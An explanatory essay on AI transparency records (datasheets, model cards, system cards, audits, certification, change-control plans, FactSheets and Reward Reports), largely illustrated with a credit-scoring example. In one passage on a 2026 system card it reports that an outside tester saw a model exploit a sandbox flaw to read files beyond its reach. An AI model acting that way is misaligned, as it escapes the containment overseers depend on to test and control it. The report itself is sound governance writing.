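# Transparency in AI development: how it is documented, assessed and kept up over a system's life

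## What AI transparency covers and which records it produces

AI transparency is the practice of giving people who need it usable information about an AI system, including how it was built and is run. That information may be a description of the data a model learned from, safety-test results, a log of changes after release, or a one-line notice that a chatbot is a machine. The people who need it include engineers inside the company, regulators, researchers, businesses that build products on someone else's model, and people whose loan applications a system has scored.

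Some of the records have established names. A model card summarises one model's intended uses, test results and limits, and a datasheet describes a dataset. A system card describes a released model and its safeguards at greater length. Several people contribute entries to IBM's FactSheets as the work proceeds. Other records are ordinary office papers, such as minutes, test logs and contracts with data suppliers.

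The international standard *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguishes the transparency of a system from that of an organisation. A system is transparent when the relevant people receive appropriate information about it, and an organisation is transparent when it communicates its activities and decisions to them. For example, a model's error rate is information about the system, while the name of the manager who approved its release is information about the organisation.

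### Traceability, explainability and communication

In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel appointed by the European Commission, made transparency one of its seven principles for trustworthy AI. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, guidance from an EU research project, explains that the group divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. The same ideas now appear in the preamble to the EU's AI Act. The passage, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 27* page, describes the seven principles as non-binding.

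Traceability means that a developer documents the datasets, how people gathered and labelled them, the algorithms, and the system's decisions. These records help people find the cause of an error. Suppose a lender's system refuses an applicant, and the lender has kept the income figure used in the calculation. A clerk can compare that figure with the applicant's payslips and find a typing error. Without it, nobody could tell whether the error came from the input or the model.

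Explainability is the ability to explain how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Ostmann and Dorobantu (2021), in *AI in Financial Services*, a report by the Alan Turing Institute for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, illustrate it with a toy model in which Y is a person's credit score and X is weekly income in pounds:

Y = 200 + 0.5X

Anyone who can read the equation knows that income is the only input and that each extra pound a week adds half a point. An applicant who needs a score of 600 must earn £800 a week, since (600 − 200) / 0.5 = 800. Even experts cannot read many machine-learning models this way. Analysts then use methods such as LIME and SHAP, which change the inputs slightly, measure how the outputs change, and use those changes to build a simpler stand-in model or rank the inputs by importance. The results are approximate, and Ostmann and Dorobantu warn that people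 who forget this may come to trust a system they do not really understand.

Communication means telling people what they are dealing with. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act obliges providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). A notice can satisfy this duty without describing how the system works or who tested it.

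Transparency and explainability are different, although people often use the words as synonyms. The toy model's equation is fully explainable, but it doesn't show who collected the income data or whether anyone checked the scores for unlawful discrimination. An image classifier that no expert can interpret may still come with a complete file of its data sources, tests and approvals. Ostmann and Dorobantu call knowledge of how a model works "system logic information" and the kind of knowledge held in such a file "process information". They argue that a refused borrower needs to know both how strongly income counts and what income the lender's system had on file. Krook, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency Regulation Toolkit for Responsible AI*, also treat explainable AI as one technique among several, including labels, disclaimers, watermarks, model cards and openness about data.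 Disputes over release documents, certificates and audits are mostly about process information.

### Records across the lifecycle

Process information accumulates over a system's whole life. Ostmann and Dorobantu divide that life into nine phases, five of design and development and four of deployment. They offer the list as illustrative because the field has no agreed one. Firms differ in who holds each record and who asks for it. For a lender with a credit-scoring model, the arrangement would be roughly as follows.

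The work begins with a business case, in which managers state what problem the model should solve and why the lender needs AI to solve it. Developers then turn the problem into system requirements, such as a limit on wrong refusals. The project team keeps both documents. Board members may want the business case before they spend money, and testers need the requirements because they define what counts as a pass. A regulator may ask for either document years later to check whether the lender has started using the model for something else.

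The next stage is data acquisition and preparation. Its records cover where the data came from, what they contain, how they were cleaned and which quality checks were run. Another company often holds these records, such as a credit bureau that sells its files to a lender. Data-protection authorities and anyone investigating discrimination have an interest in them, as do copyright owners when the system generates text or images. *AI System Documentation* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, suggests extra documentation for generative AI to clarify how outputs draw on copyrighted training material.

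During the building phase, developers choose a method, train several candidate models and keep the best. Audit AI, which commented on the NTIA's inquiry, said the minimum record should include everything someone would need to retrain the model, including the dataset, architecture, settings, training schedule and random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). That is a demanding standard, and the NTIA notes that intellectual property rights may cover such documentation. During validation and verification, the testing team then measures the model against its requirements. The team holds the results and the test procedures, which executives, auditors, regulators and customers all have reason to request.

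Deployment starts with integration, when the lender connects the model to its other software and trains its loan officers. If the lender bought the model from a vendor, the record is now split between the two companies, because the vendor has the training and test files while the lender knows how it configured the product. Protofect, another company that commented to the NTIA, wanted deployers to record what they deployed, what they changed between development and deployment, and what problems they met. Operation then produces records of the inputs and outputs of individual decisions, which are the records a refused applicant needs. Monitoring, which runs alongside operation, produces performance figures and incident reports. Risk and compliance staff read these first, and a financial supervisor may demand them later.

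The last phase is updating or retirement. Updating a model like this one means retraining it on newer data. After each successful update, the model goes through the earlier phases again, so a complete record would include new data notes and test results for every version. Retirement raises the question of how long to keep the records. The NTIA favoured keeping them throughout development and deployment and for some years after. The law firm DLA Piper had proposed three years after a system falls out of use, and a group of music-industry associations had proposed at least seven.

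These nine phases form one side of a grid. Along the other side Ostmann and Dorobantu set four levels of information, which run from the concrete to the abstract. For the data phase they come out like this:

- Substantive information is the content of the dataset, or summary statistics about it.
- Procedural information covers how people collected, checked and processed the data.
- Governance information identifies who answers for that work and who oversees it.
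- Information on adherence to norms and standards covers whether the work complied with any recognised rule.

The nine phases and four levels form a grid of 36 cells, and a company can fill one cell while leaving the next one empty, for example by publishing a test score without disclosing how it ran the test. The grid is useful mainly for locating such gaps. It does not rank the cells, and Ostmann and Dorobantu say that the right level of detail depends on what the information is for. In practice, the phases do not follow a neat sequence, because development teams return to earlier phases and some systems continue to adapt while in use.

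The grid was written in 2021 with financial firms in mind. It still fits the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, because Ostmann and Dorobantu apply all four levels to work done by outside suppliers. With these models, however, far more organizations hold records. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a small number of providers whose models are components of millions of other systems. One developer has the training records, and each company that uses the model in its own system has its own record of integration, operation and monitoring.

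ISO/IEC 12792, the taxonomy standard published in November 2025, sorts much the same material by subject instead of by phase. Its four parts cover the context of a system (including labour practices and environmental effects), the system itself, the models inside it, and the datasets. The parts are modular, which suits long supply chains. For example, a company that builds a product on an openly released model can write its own system-level documentation, refer readers to the original developer's model-level documentation, and omit the developer's advice on uses irrelevant to the product. The standard uses the term "evolutive system" for a system whose behaviour can change without explicit action by its developer, for instance because it keeps learning from its users. The taxonomy provides a shared vocabulary, and organisations remain free to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing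 each item.

### Disclosure to the public, to customers and to regulators

A transparency record may be public or available to only a few people. The AI Act requires records for three kinds of recipient. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for regulators who request it, give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and publish a summary of the model's training content. If the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights and basic documentation are public, the provider needs only the public summary and a copyright policy, unless the model carries systemic risk.

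The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice for these models shows how far the versions differ. For each item, the form has separate tick-boxes for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities and companies building on the model.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
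| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Main steps and design choices in training | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Description | Description | Description |

The form has no column for the public. The code's text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information. Regulators must state a legal basis and a purpose when they ask for an item, and must keep what they receive confidential. A developer could therefore complete the whole form while the public sees only a training-data summary and a contact address.

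Companies have reasons for withholding information, some better than others. ISO/IEC's examples are proprietary source code, contracts that forbid naming a dataset's funder, and privacy concerns over how much individual data labellers earned. Readers also want different information. A borrower may want to know how a 3% pay rise would affect a loan application, as Ostmann and Dorobantu point out, while a regulator looks for evidence on performance and compliance. "Customer" is ambiguous here, since it can mean the borrower or the bank that bought the model.

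### Evaluation, audit and certification

Many of these records give the result of a check, and what a reader can conclude from that result depends on the kind of check.

An evaluation is the test itself. *Audit Cards* (2025) breaks the process into designing a method, running it and publishing the results in some form. The method might be a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. A developer can do all of this alone on its own model, including writing the report.

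An audit examines a system or organisation against stated claims or criteria. Insiders can carry one out, though some definitions exclude them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its term as rigorous verification by third parties who have deep and secure access to non-public information and examine a company's practices as well as its models. An evaluation might find that the lender's model wrongly refuses 4% of good applicants. An auditor would ask whether that figure came from the model now in use, whether the test sample resembled real applicants, and whether the lender had left out a less favourable result.

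Sources define "audit" differently. *Audit Cards* applies the word to any formal evaluation that an organisation performs systematically. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for work that also covers the process and continues over time. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Nearly two-thirds of these conceptualised or proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. They contrast this with aerospace, where auditors are independent, follow a traceable process under a standard, and test system-level faults with system-level evidence. Their search ended in November 2024, so it misses the most recent practice. Still, readers learn very little from the word "audited" unless they know who did the audit, what criteria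 they used and what access they had.

Certification ends in a formal statement. ISO/IEC adopts a general definition of attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that a party has shown it meets specified requirements. An attestation is called a declaration when a company issues it about itself and certification when a third party issues it. The statement conveys assurance but does not by itself create a legal guarantee. PyKale's *Process transparency*, a web page that restates the Turing framework, adds that auditors may verify process information in more detail than certifiers do. The lender's certificate would confirm that the lender met a named standard when the certifier examined it, but a reader might never see the 4%.

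### The question in dispute

Model cards, audit reports and certificates are dated, but development and use of a system may continue after that date. The central question is whether a dated document or certificate can show how developers built, tested and changed a system, or whether they must keep the record up to date for as long as the system is developed and used. On the certificate view, a fixed, dated and checkable document or certificate secures transparency best. On the continuing view, transparency is a property of the development process that developers must maintain throughout. On the audience view, a disclosure is adequate only for a given reader making a given decision. On the verification view, published information is trustworthy only when independent parties with deeper access check it.

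## The case for a dated document or certificate

Suppose a lender is choosing between credit-scoring models from two vendors. If both vendors supply a document with the same headings, the lender can compare them and see, for instance, that one vendor tested on recent applicants and the other on applicants from six years ago. The lender can then name the document in the purchase contract, which obliges the vendor to deliver the version described there. If refused applicants sue three years later, both sides can look up what the vendor claimed on the day of the sale. A web page that the vendor rewrites whenever the model changes is much less useful for these purposes, unless someone keeps the old versions.

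A written statement also creates a legal risk for whoever makes it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) list this risk among the drawbacks of documenting a dataset. Supporters of certificates see it as part of the document's value, because a company that could be sued over a false statement has a reason to check it first. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) hope that people affected by a model will use its card to pursue remedies.

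Certificates also spare readers from having to judge the technical evidence themselves. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, compares this with buying a coffee, where customers rely on the food-safety training of the person behind the counter instead of inspecting the kitchen. A borrower faced with a table of error rates is in much the same position. Some of the group's members work for firms that sell audits, including Ernst & Young, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Still, most borrowers will almost certainly never read a test report.

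### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Gebru and colleagues took the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their version for datasets has more than fifty questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. For a lender's file of past loans, the answers would cover who paid for the file, whether anyone checked the stated incomes, whom to write to about an error, and whether the file includes every applicant or only those who received a loan. The last answer matters because a file of successful applicants cannot show how the refused ones would have repaid.

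"Datasheets for Datasets" recommends that the people who collect the data read its questions before they start and answer them as they work. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers because they want dataset creators to reconsider their choices while they can still change them. They rewrote some of the questions after trials with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also ask for facts, such as whether people consented to the use of their data, instead of asking whether the dataset complies with regulations.

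A datasheet is the maker's own description of a dataset, and Gebru and colleagues do not offer it as proof of the contents. They want each updated version of the data to come with an updated datasheet. That is manageable for a file that changes once a year, but they accept that data arriving in a constant stream would need different questions.

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card as a one- or two-page record with nine sections. It begins with the model's details (developer, date, version, type, licence), followed by its intended uses and the uses for which it is unsuitable. The next sections cover factors that may affect performance, such as age group or lighting, then the metrics, evaluation data, training data and results. The last two cover ethical considerations and caveats.

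Developers should report the results separately for each group of people, and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide a bad result. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 4% of good applicants. If women over 60 make up a tenth of good applicants, the model could be refusing 13% of them and 3% of the rest (0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 3 = 4). Mitchell and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in one of their own sample cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it gave other groups that label.

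Their other sample card covers TOXICITY, a model that scores online comments for rudeness, and gives results for two versions. Version 1 performed poorly on test sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Version 5 performed more evenly after its developers worked to reduce the bias. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that every new release needs an updated card. The example also supports the certificate view, since nobody could have compared the two versions if the developers had overwritten the results for version 1.

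Frontier developers now issue much longer documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and each section identifies the configuration tested. The tests cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), the model's own welfare, and capabilities. The results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. But the card describes the training data in only a few general sentences, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

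A document like this can commit a company to awkward statements that anyone can quote back to it later. In the September card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It also disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files it should not have reached.

Stable headings also make successive cards easier to compare. Anthropic replaced this model within ten weeks (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days after the replacement's release, Mowshowitz's blog post on its system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), concentrated on what was new. The order and numbering of the sections had hardly changed, which makes that kind of reading much quicker.

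Developers sometimes correct release documents after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The card's change log of 11 June lists mislabelled figures, a wrong test setting and a revised description of some safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests six days later. Dated corrections fit the certificate view, provided that readers can still find out what the document contained on a given day. But these logs track changes to the text, so readers cannot infer from them that the model has stayed the same.

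### Tighter reporting of tests

A test score means little without a description of the test, and several recent formats are designed to provide one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. An assessor gives the developer's report one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest. The points measure only the reporting, so a report on a very dangerous model could earn full marks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to learn which of the standard's recommendations developers would find hard to follow.

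*Audit Cards* proposes a checklist for recording the circumstances of an audit, such as who the auditors were and what access they had. The checklist works for any kind of assessment and can accompany a model card or datasheet.

In June 2026 a larger project, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), drew on 52 papers about evaluation practice to work out what information should accompany a test result. Its framework covers a test's design, preparation, execution, upkeep and publication. It also identifies each result by a longer path than the usual model, benchmark and score. For example, if GPT-5 is said to score 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests, the path shows that this is its accuracy on the advanced part of one benchmark, MATH-500, as it appears in a collection by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Someone who had seen a lower MATH score elsewhere could then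 check whether the two numbers measure the same thing.

Reuel and colleagues attach four signals to the results, which show whether the settings needed to repeat a test are public, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Very few published results include all the settings. Software gathers most of the information from existing sources, because evaluators have been slow to fill in another form. This makes the cards quicker to produce than a hand-written datasheet, but it loses the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from dataset creators.

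AI documentation comes in many formats, and a common template would make documents easier to compare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been drafting a standard for documenting the characteristics of AI systems and datasets. The Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes a session at which companies discussed the draft with the agency. Universal templates would define the shared fields, and "profiles" would let sectors such as finance or healthcare specify how those fields apply to them. For example, a template might include a field for the error rate, and a profile for lenders might define it as the rate of wrongful refusals. Participants also asked for plain-language examples and for trials with companies outside the technology sector. The trials seem especially important, because a template that only AI developers can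 fill in would be little help to a bank that has to document a model it bought.

### How certification works

A certificate adds an independent body's decision to the developer's documents. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the decision may concern an organisation, its personnel, a system or a product, and the certifier usually issues a mark or label. To be credible, the certifier normally needs its own accreditation from an organisation such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

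Someone has to write the criteria before a certifier can apply them. A joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, in 2023. Volunteers from law, computing, auditing and other fields wrote the ethical transparency criteria for CertifAIEd, a certification programme run by the engineering association IEEE. IEEE says these criteria are not one of its consensus standards. In the EU, legislators put the requirements for high-risk AI systems in the AI Act and left the technical detail to European standards bodies.

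The certifier must then decide how demanding the examination should be. CertifAIEd begins with a risk profile of the product. A low-impact system must meet the smallest set of requirements, while a system that could injure people or damage their welfare must meet all of them. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a scheme developed with the Swiss certifier CertX, in which the applicant first assesses the risk and the certifier verifies that assessment. The verification matters because an applicant has an obvious reason to describe its own product as low-risk.

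Forster and colleagues drew on 38 standards, laws and guidance documents to list objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance". Transparency alone has 29 objectives and 53 means. A typical objective, under reliability, is that the applicant should define performance metrics for the system. To meet it, the applicant chooses suitable metrics for each task, states the performance it expects on the training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice. For example, a vendor supplying a lender might have to explain why it measured wrongful refusals as well as overall accuracy.

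For CertifAIEd, the evidence includes organisation charts, design specifications, user manuals and a mechanism for challenging the system's decisions. Assessors score it from 1 to 5. A 3 is normally a pass, but an element with a particularly strong risk may need a higher score.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI work. The standard has an annex of 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. Auditors first review the documents and then check whether staff follow them. The standard does not prescribe what error rate a lender should accept, so a lender could pass with a sound procedure for deciding the rate.

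Under the AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before placing it on the market. For credit scoring and most other uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does this alone. It checks its own quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which in ISO/IEC's terms is a declaration rather than a certification, and applies the CE mark.

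Fewer systems need an outside assessor. A provider of biometric systems may assess itself only if it has applied the relevant European standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. That body examines the quality-management system and the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the law on those products already requires. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties and do not go through this procedure.

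| | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd (ethical transparency) | EU conformity assessment of a credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation's management system for AI | A product, service or system and the organisations responsible for it | One high-risk system |
| Who decides | An outside certifier | An outside certifier | The provider |
| Result | Certificate | Certification at one of three levels | Declaration of conformity and CE mark |
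| What it attests | The organisation has the required policies and controls and follows them | The evidence met the transparency criteria for that level | The provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance with the Act |
| What it does not attest | That any particular model is accurate, fair or safe | Accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, which have their own criteria | That anyone outside the company has checked |

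These differences weaken the claim that a certificate saves readers from having to make their own judgement. A borrower who sees a CE mark may well assume that an inspector has examined the model, and a business customer may mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for an assessment of the product. The Schwartz Reisman Institute favours certification, but it found that early AI standards concentrated on how organisations make decisions and didn't specify what those decisions should achieve. It wants governments to set those objectives, and warns that buyers will otherwise be unable to compare certifications. Readers of a certificate can skip the test data, but they still need to know what the certifier examined and what counted as a pass.

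Documentation and certification can also support each other. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), written while the AI Act was still a draft, proposes using model cards and data cards as the basis for certification in the EU. A developer would describe the system once, in a form that both customers and certifiers could use.

### Expiry, surveillance and reassessment

An obvious objection is that a certificate goes out of date. A vendor could retrain its model the week after the certifier's visit and keep displaying the mark. IEEE warns that the criteria may also fall behind current technology, law and good practice unless someone updates them.

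Defenders of certificates can answer that many schemes already provide for checks after a certificate is issued. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier checks parts of the management system in a surveillance audit at least once a year, and reassesses the system more fully before renewing the certificate. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, or five years for AI in a regulated product. The notified body audits the provider periodically and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements.

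Annual visits are a good way to keep a certificate current for a management system, which changes slowly, but they are less convincing for models. A company that released a new model every ten weeks would release about fifteen during the life of one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That certificate could remain accurate throughout because it describes the company's management system, not its models. A certificate for a specific model would be out of date long before the first annual visit.

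The expiry dates also don't apply to the credit-scoring system, because its provider never receives a certificate. The main safeguard there is the Act's rule that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A new font on the results page would not qualify, but the provider would need a new assessment if it unexpectedly had to retrain the model and accuracy fell below what the Act requires, or if it made an unplanned decision to market the same model for screening tenants.

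The rule ties reassessment to changes in the system, which is more sensible than tying it to the calendar. Its weakness is that the provider usually makes the first judgement about whether a change affects compliance. The provider cannot judge this honestly without testing the new version and comparing the results with the old ones. If it stopped keeping records after the first assessment, it would have no reliable way of knowing when it needed another.

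### Changes approved in advance

Requiring a full reassessment for every update would be slow and might discourage vendors from fixing a faulty model. Lawmakers have therefore let companies include some future changes in the original assessment. Article 43(4) of the AI Act does this for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the initial assessment are not substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. The lender's vendor might specify that the model will adjust to new repayment data each month, with fixed limits on how much its error rates may change.

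The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

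A manufacturer might sell software that looks for signs of eye disease in photographs of the retina. It expects clinics to buy a new type of camera, so its plan covers retraining the software on images from that camera. The plan specifies where the images will come from, which test set the manufacturer will use, and the minimum share of diseased eyes that the new version must detect. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another submission to the FDA. If it fails, the old version stays in use. Changing the software to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer would normally have to go back to the FDA.

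The two arrangements give outsiders very different amounts of control. The FDA can reject a plan whose tests are too weak. A credit-scoring provider in the EU writes its own list of permitted changes and approves it in its own assessment. A regulator may examine the file later, but nobody outside the company has to approve the list beforehand.

Approval in advance still depends partly on continuing documentation, because a company can show that an update stayed within its plan only if it recorded the version, the data and the test results at the time. CertifAIEd goes further by requiring companies to log the system's behaviour for every input, send the logs regularly to a central server for audit, and tell users when the product's behaviour changes. A certifier who applies these rules is partly judging whether the company will keep good records after certification.

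One claim of the certificate view survives: outsiders need fixed points. A contract has to refer to a particular version, and a court needs to know what the company had promised by a particular date. Even a continuous record would have to consist of dated entries to be of much use for either purpose. So the concession mostly concerns what developers must keep on file, and much less what outsiders can see. The AI Act does require the vendor to describe its planned changes in the instructions it gives the lender, but the borrower has no such instructions, and the CE mark looks the same before and after each update.

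## The case for a record kept throughout development

A release document can contain only what someone wrote down earlier or still remembers. Suppose a lender's data scientist deletes 3,000 loan files in March because the incomes look wrong, and her company writes its model card in November. If she has changed jobs by then, her colleagues can see that the files are missing but have to guess why. A wrong guess will look as authoritative on the card as a reason recorded in March. On the continuing view, the record should therefore begin long before release, even for a model that never changes afterwards.

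Raji and Yang (2019) make a related argument in *ABOUT ML*, which introduced a Partnership on AI project on documentation standards. They treat documentation as both an artefact, comparable to a nutrition label, and the process of producing it. They argue that the process is valuable in itself because it makes a team think about ethical implications at every stage of the lifecycle. A team that states its goals at the start can also compare later work with them. If the lender's team wrote "for loans under £5,000" in January, someone will probably notice in June if the test data contain many mortgages. Internal documents also show employees what they are contributing to, which gives them a chance to object while the work is under way.

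Raji and Yang argue for these benefits but do not test them. Most of the benefits go to the developer, so a supporter of certificates could accept the whole argument, tell developers to keep good notes, and still want the public to receive one finished document.

### Recording facts as people work

IBM Research has a detailed method for collecting facts during development. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, based it on their experience of documenting nearly two dozen models. The contributors to a FactSheet are the business owner who requests the model, the data scientist who builds it, the validator who tests it independently and the engineer who runs it. Recording facts during the work should make them more accurate. A separate FactSheets team designs the process. Richards and colleagues illustrate the method with Priya, a data scientist,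 and Carmen, a validator who has to assess Priya's model. It has seven steps:

1. The FactSheets team interviews future readers. It asks Carmen what decisions she has to make and how much she knows about the algorithms.
2. The team interviews the people who will supply the facts. One question for Priya is what she did while creating the model that nobody else knows about.
3. The team writes a template, which is a list of questions, and decides whether software or a person will answer each one.
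4. The team fills in the template itself as a trial, looking for gaps and unfamiliar jargon.
5. The people who did the work fill it in for a real model, each answering for their own part.
6. Readers imagine doing their jobs with the finished FactSheet. They identify what is missing, unnecessary or confusing, and rank the contents by importance.
7. The team improves the template and writes others for new readers, such as regulators or an ethics board.

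The second step deals most directly with lost facts. Priya might mention that she dropped a variable because a hospital recorded it differently after 2018, a reason nobody could work out from the finished model. Richards and colleagues warn that if organisations skip these steps, staff will later keep asking each other for missing information or base their tests on faulty assumptions about the data. They recommend starting with a 30-minute conversation with one person in each role. They do not report a comparison between FactSheets written during the work and documents written afterwards, so the gain in accuracy is plausible but unmeasured.

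The method is also better for collecting facts than for keeping them current. Richards and colleagues want a FactSheet to cover a model's whole life, including its deployment and use. But their ten-question template for IBM's open model catalogue has no question about versions or later changes, so a company could follow all seven steps and still publish a FactSheet that describes the model at only one point in time.

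### Revisiting design choices

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, look for lessons in environmental impact statements, which a 1970 law requires US agencies to write for major projects. In their account, officials assessed the effects piecemeal, and the statements came to justify projects instead of holding anyone to the predictions in them. Mehta and colleagues see the same danger in one-off AI documents. But they admire the agencies' duty to respond to every public comment, although a single project in 2020 drew about 59,000.

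Mehta and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. It combined several models with safety classifiers, and Meta planned to retrain it on users' feedback. They argue that a model card for each classifier would not explain how the whole system behaves. A system card partly addresses this problem because it covers the safeguards, but it still describes the system at a single point in time.

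Reward Reports are meant to record how a system changes over time. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes them for systems that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and for other systems that developers repeatedly retrain. Designers choose the reward, and the consequences of a poor choice may not appear until the system is in use. A report has six sections: basic details, the goal of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the technical implementation, the evaluation, and maintenance. The last contains a schedule for revisiting the report, a list of events that should prompt an earlier review, and a changelog. At each review the designers compare what happened with what they expected, then record what they changed and why. An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), calls such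 reports "design receipts".

Gilbert and colleagues concluded that a series of model cards would not do the same job as a record kept throughout development, partly because a model card does not cover why the designers chose a particular learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would prove them wrong.

They demonstrate the method with a hypothetical system at a real motorway exit near Oakland, California. The system recommends speeds and lanes to self-driving cars so that they smooth the traffic around them. With the values in the example, its reward at any moment is:

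r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − h, 0)

Here v is the overall speed of the traffic in metres per second, h is the gap in seconds between a guided car and the vehicle ahead, and the sum is over all guided cars. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two guided cars each follow 0.6 seconds behind another vehicle, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 19.92. The reward is higher when traffic moves steadily near the target speed with safe gaps, regardless of which vehicles get through.

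In the story, California's transport department switches the system on in January 2021 and agrees to meet officials from Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks. In February the designers extend the stretch of road used for planning from 500 to 800 metres because the real results are worse than the simulation predicted. In April the department reports that the system is holding back diesel vehicles. The officials start monitoring diesel traffic but do not change the reward, since nobody has complained. In May they note a sharp fall in diesel traffic at the exit. In June residents of a neighbouring city complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. The officials look through the earlier entries, find the cause and set up a taskforce.

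The log helped the officials diagnose the problem from an observation made ten weeks earlier, but it did not lead them to act in May, when they already had the figures. The example also contains a small mistake that is easy to make in a living document. The section on known failures dates the first record of the diesel problem to version 0.3, while the changelog lists it under version 0.4. When the same fact appears in several places, someone has to keep the copies consistent.

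Gilbert and colleagues also wrote a report on a real system, MovieLens, a film-recommendation site that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. The report's changelog covers changes to the site up to 2015. For example, the site used to rank films only by the rating it predicted a user would give, but from version 4.0 it gave that prediction a weight of 0.9 and recent popularity 0.1. A user who wondered why popular films had moved up the list could find the answer in the changelog. However, Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report from a published history of the site, so it is not evidence of how well a team keeps such a log as it works.

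Mehta and colleagues, who include Gilbert, also concede that Reward Reports do not track a system's performance on key measures over time. They propose repeating a standard set of tests and sorting users' feedback under the same measures, so that successive reports contain comparable numbers. Without these numbers, a changelog could explain every decision without showing whether the system had improved.

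### A registry of documents

A company may keep good notes on a system and still not know which ones apply to the current version. Karanxha and Ofem (2025), in *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, propose a Transparency Artefact Registry to solve this problem. An "artefact" is any item that provides information about the system, such as a model card or a test report. They treat transparency as ongoing, whereas most of the existing methods they reviewed examine it at a single point in time, which they call a compliance "snapshot".

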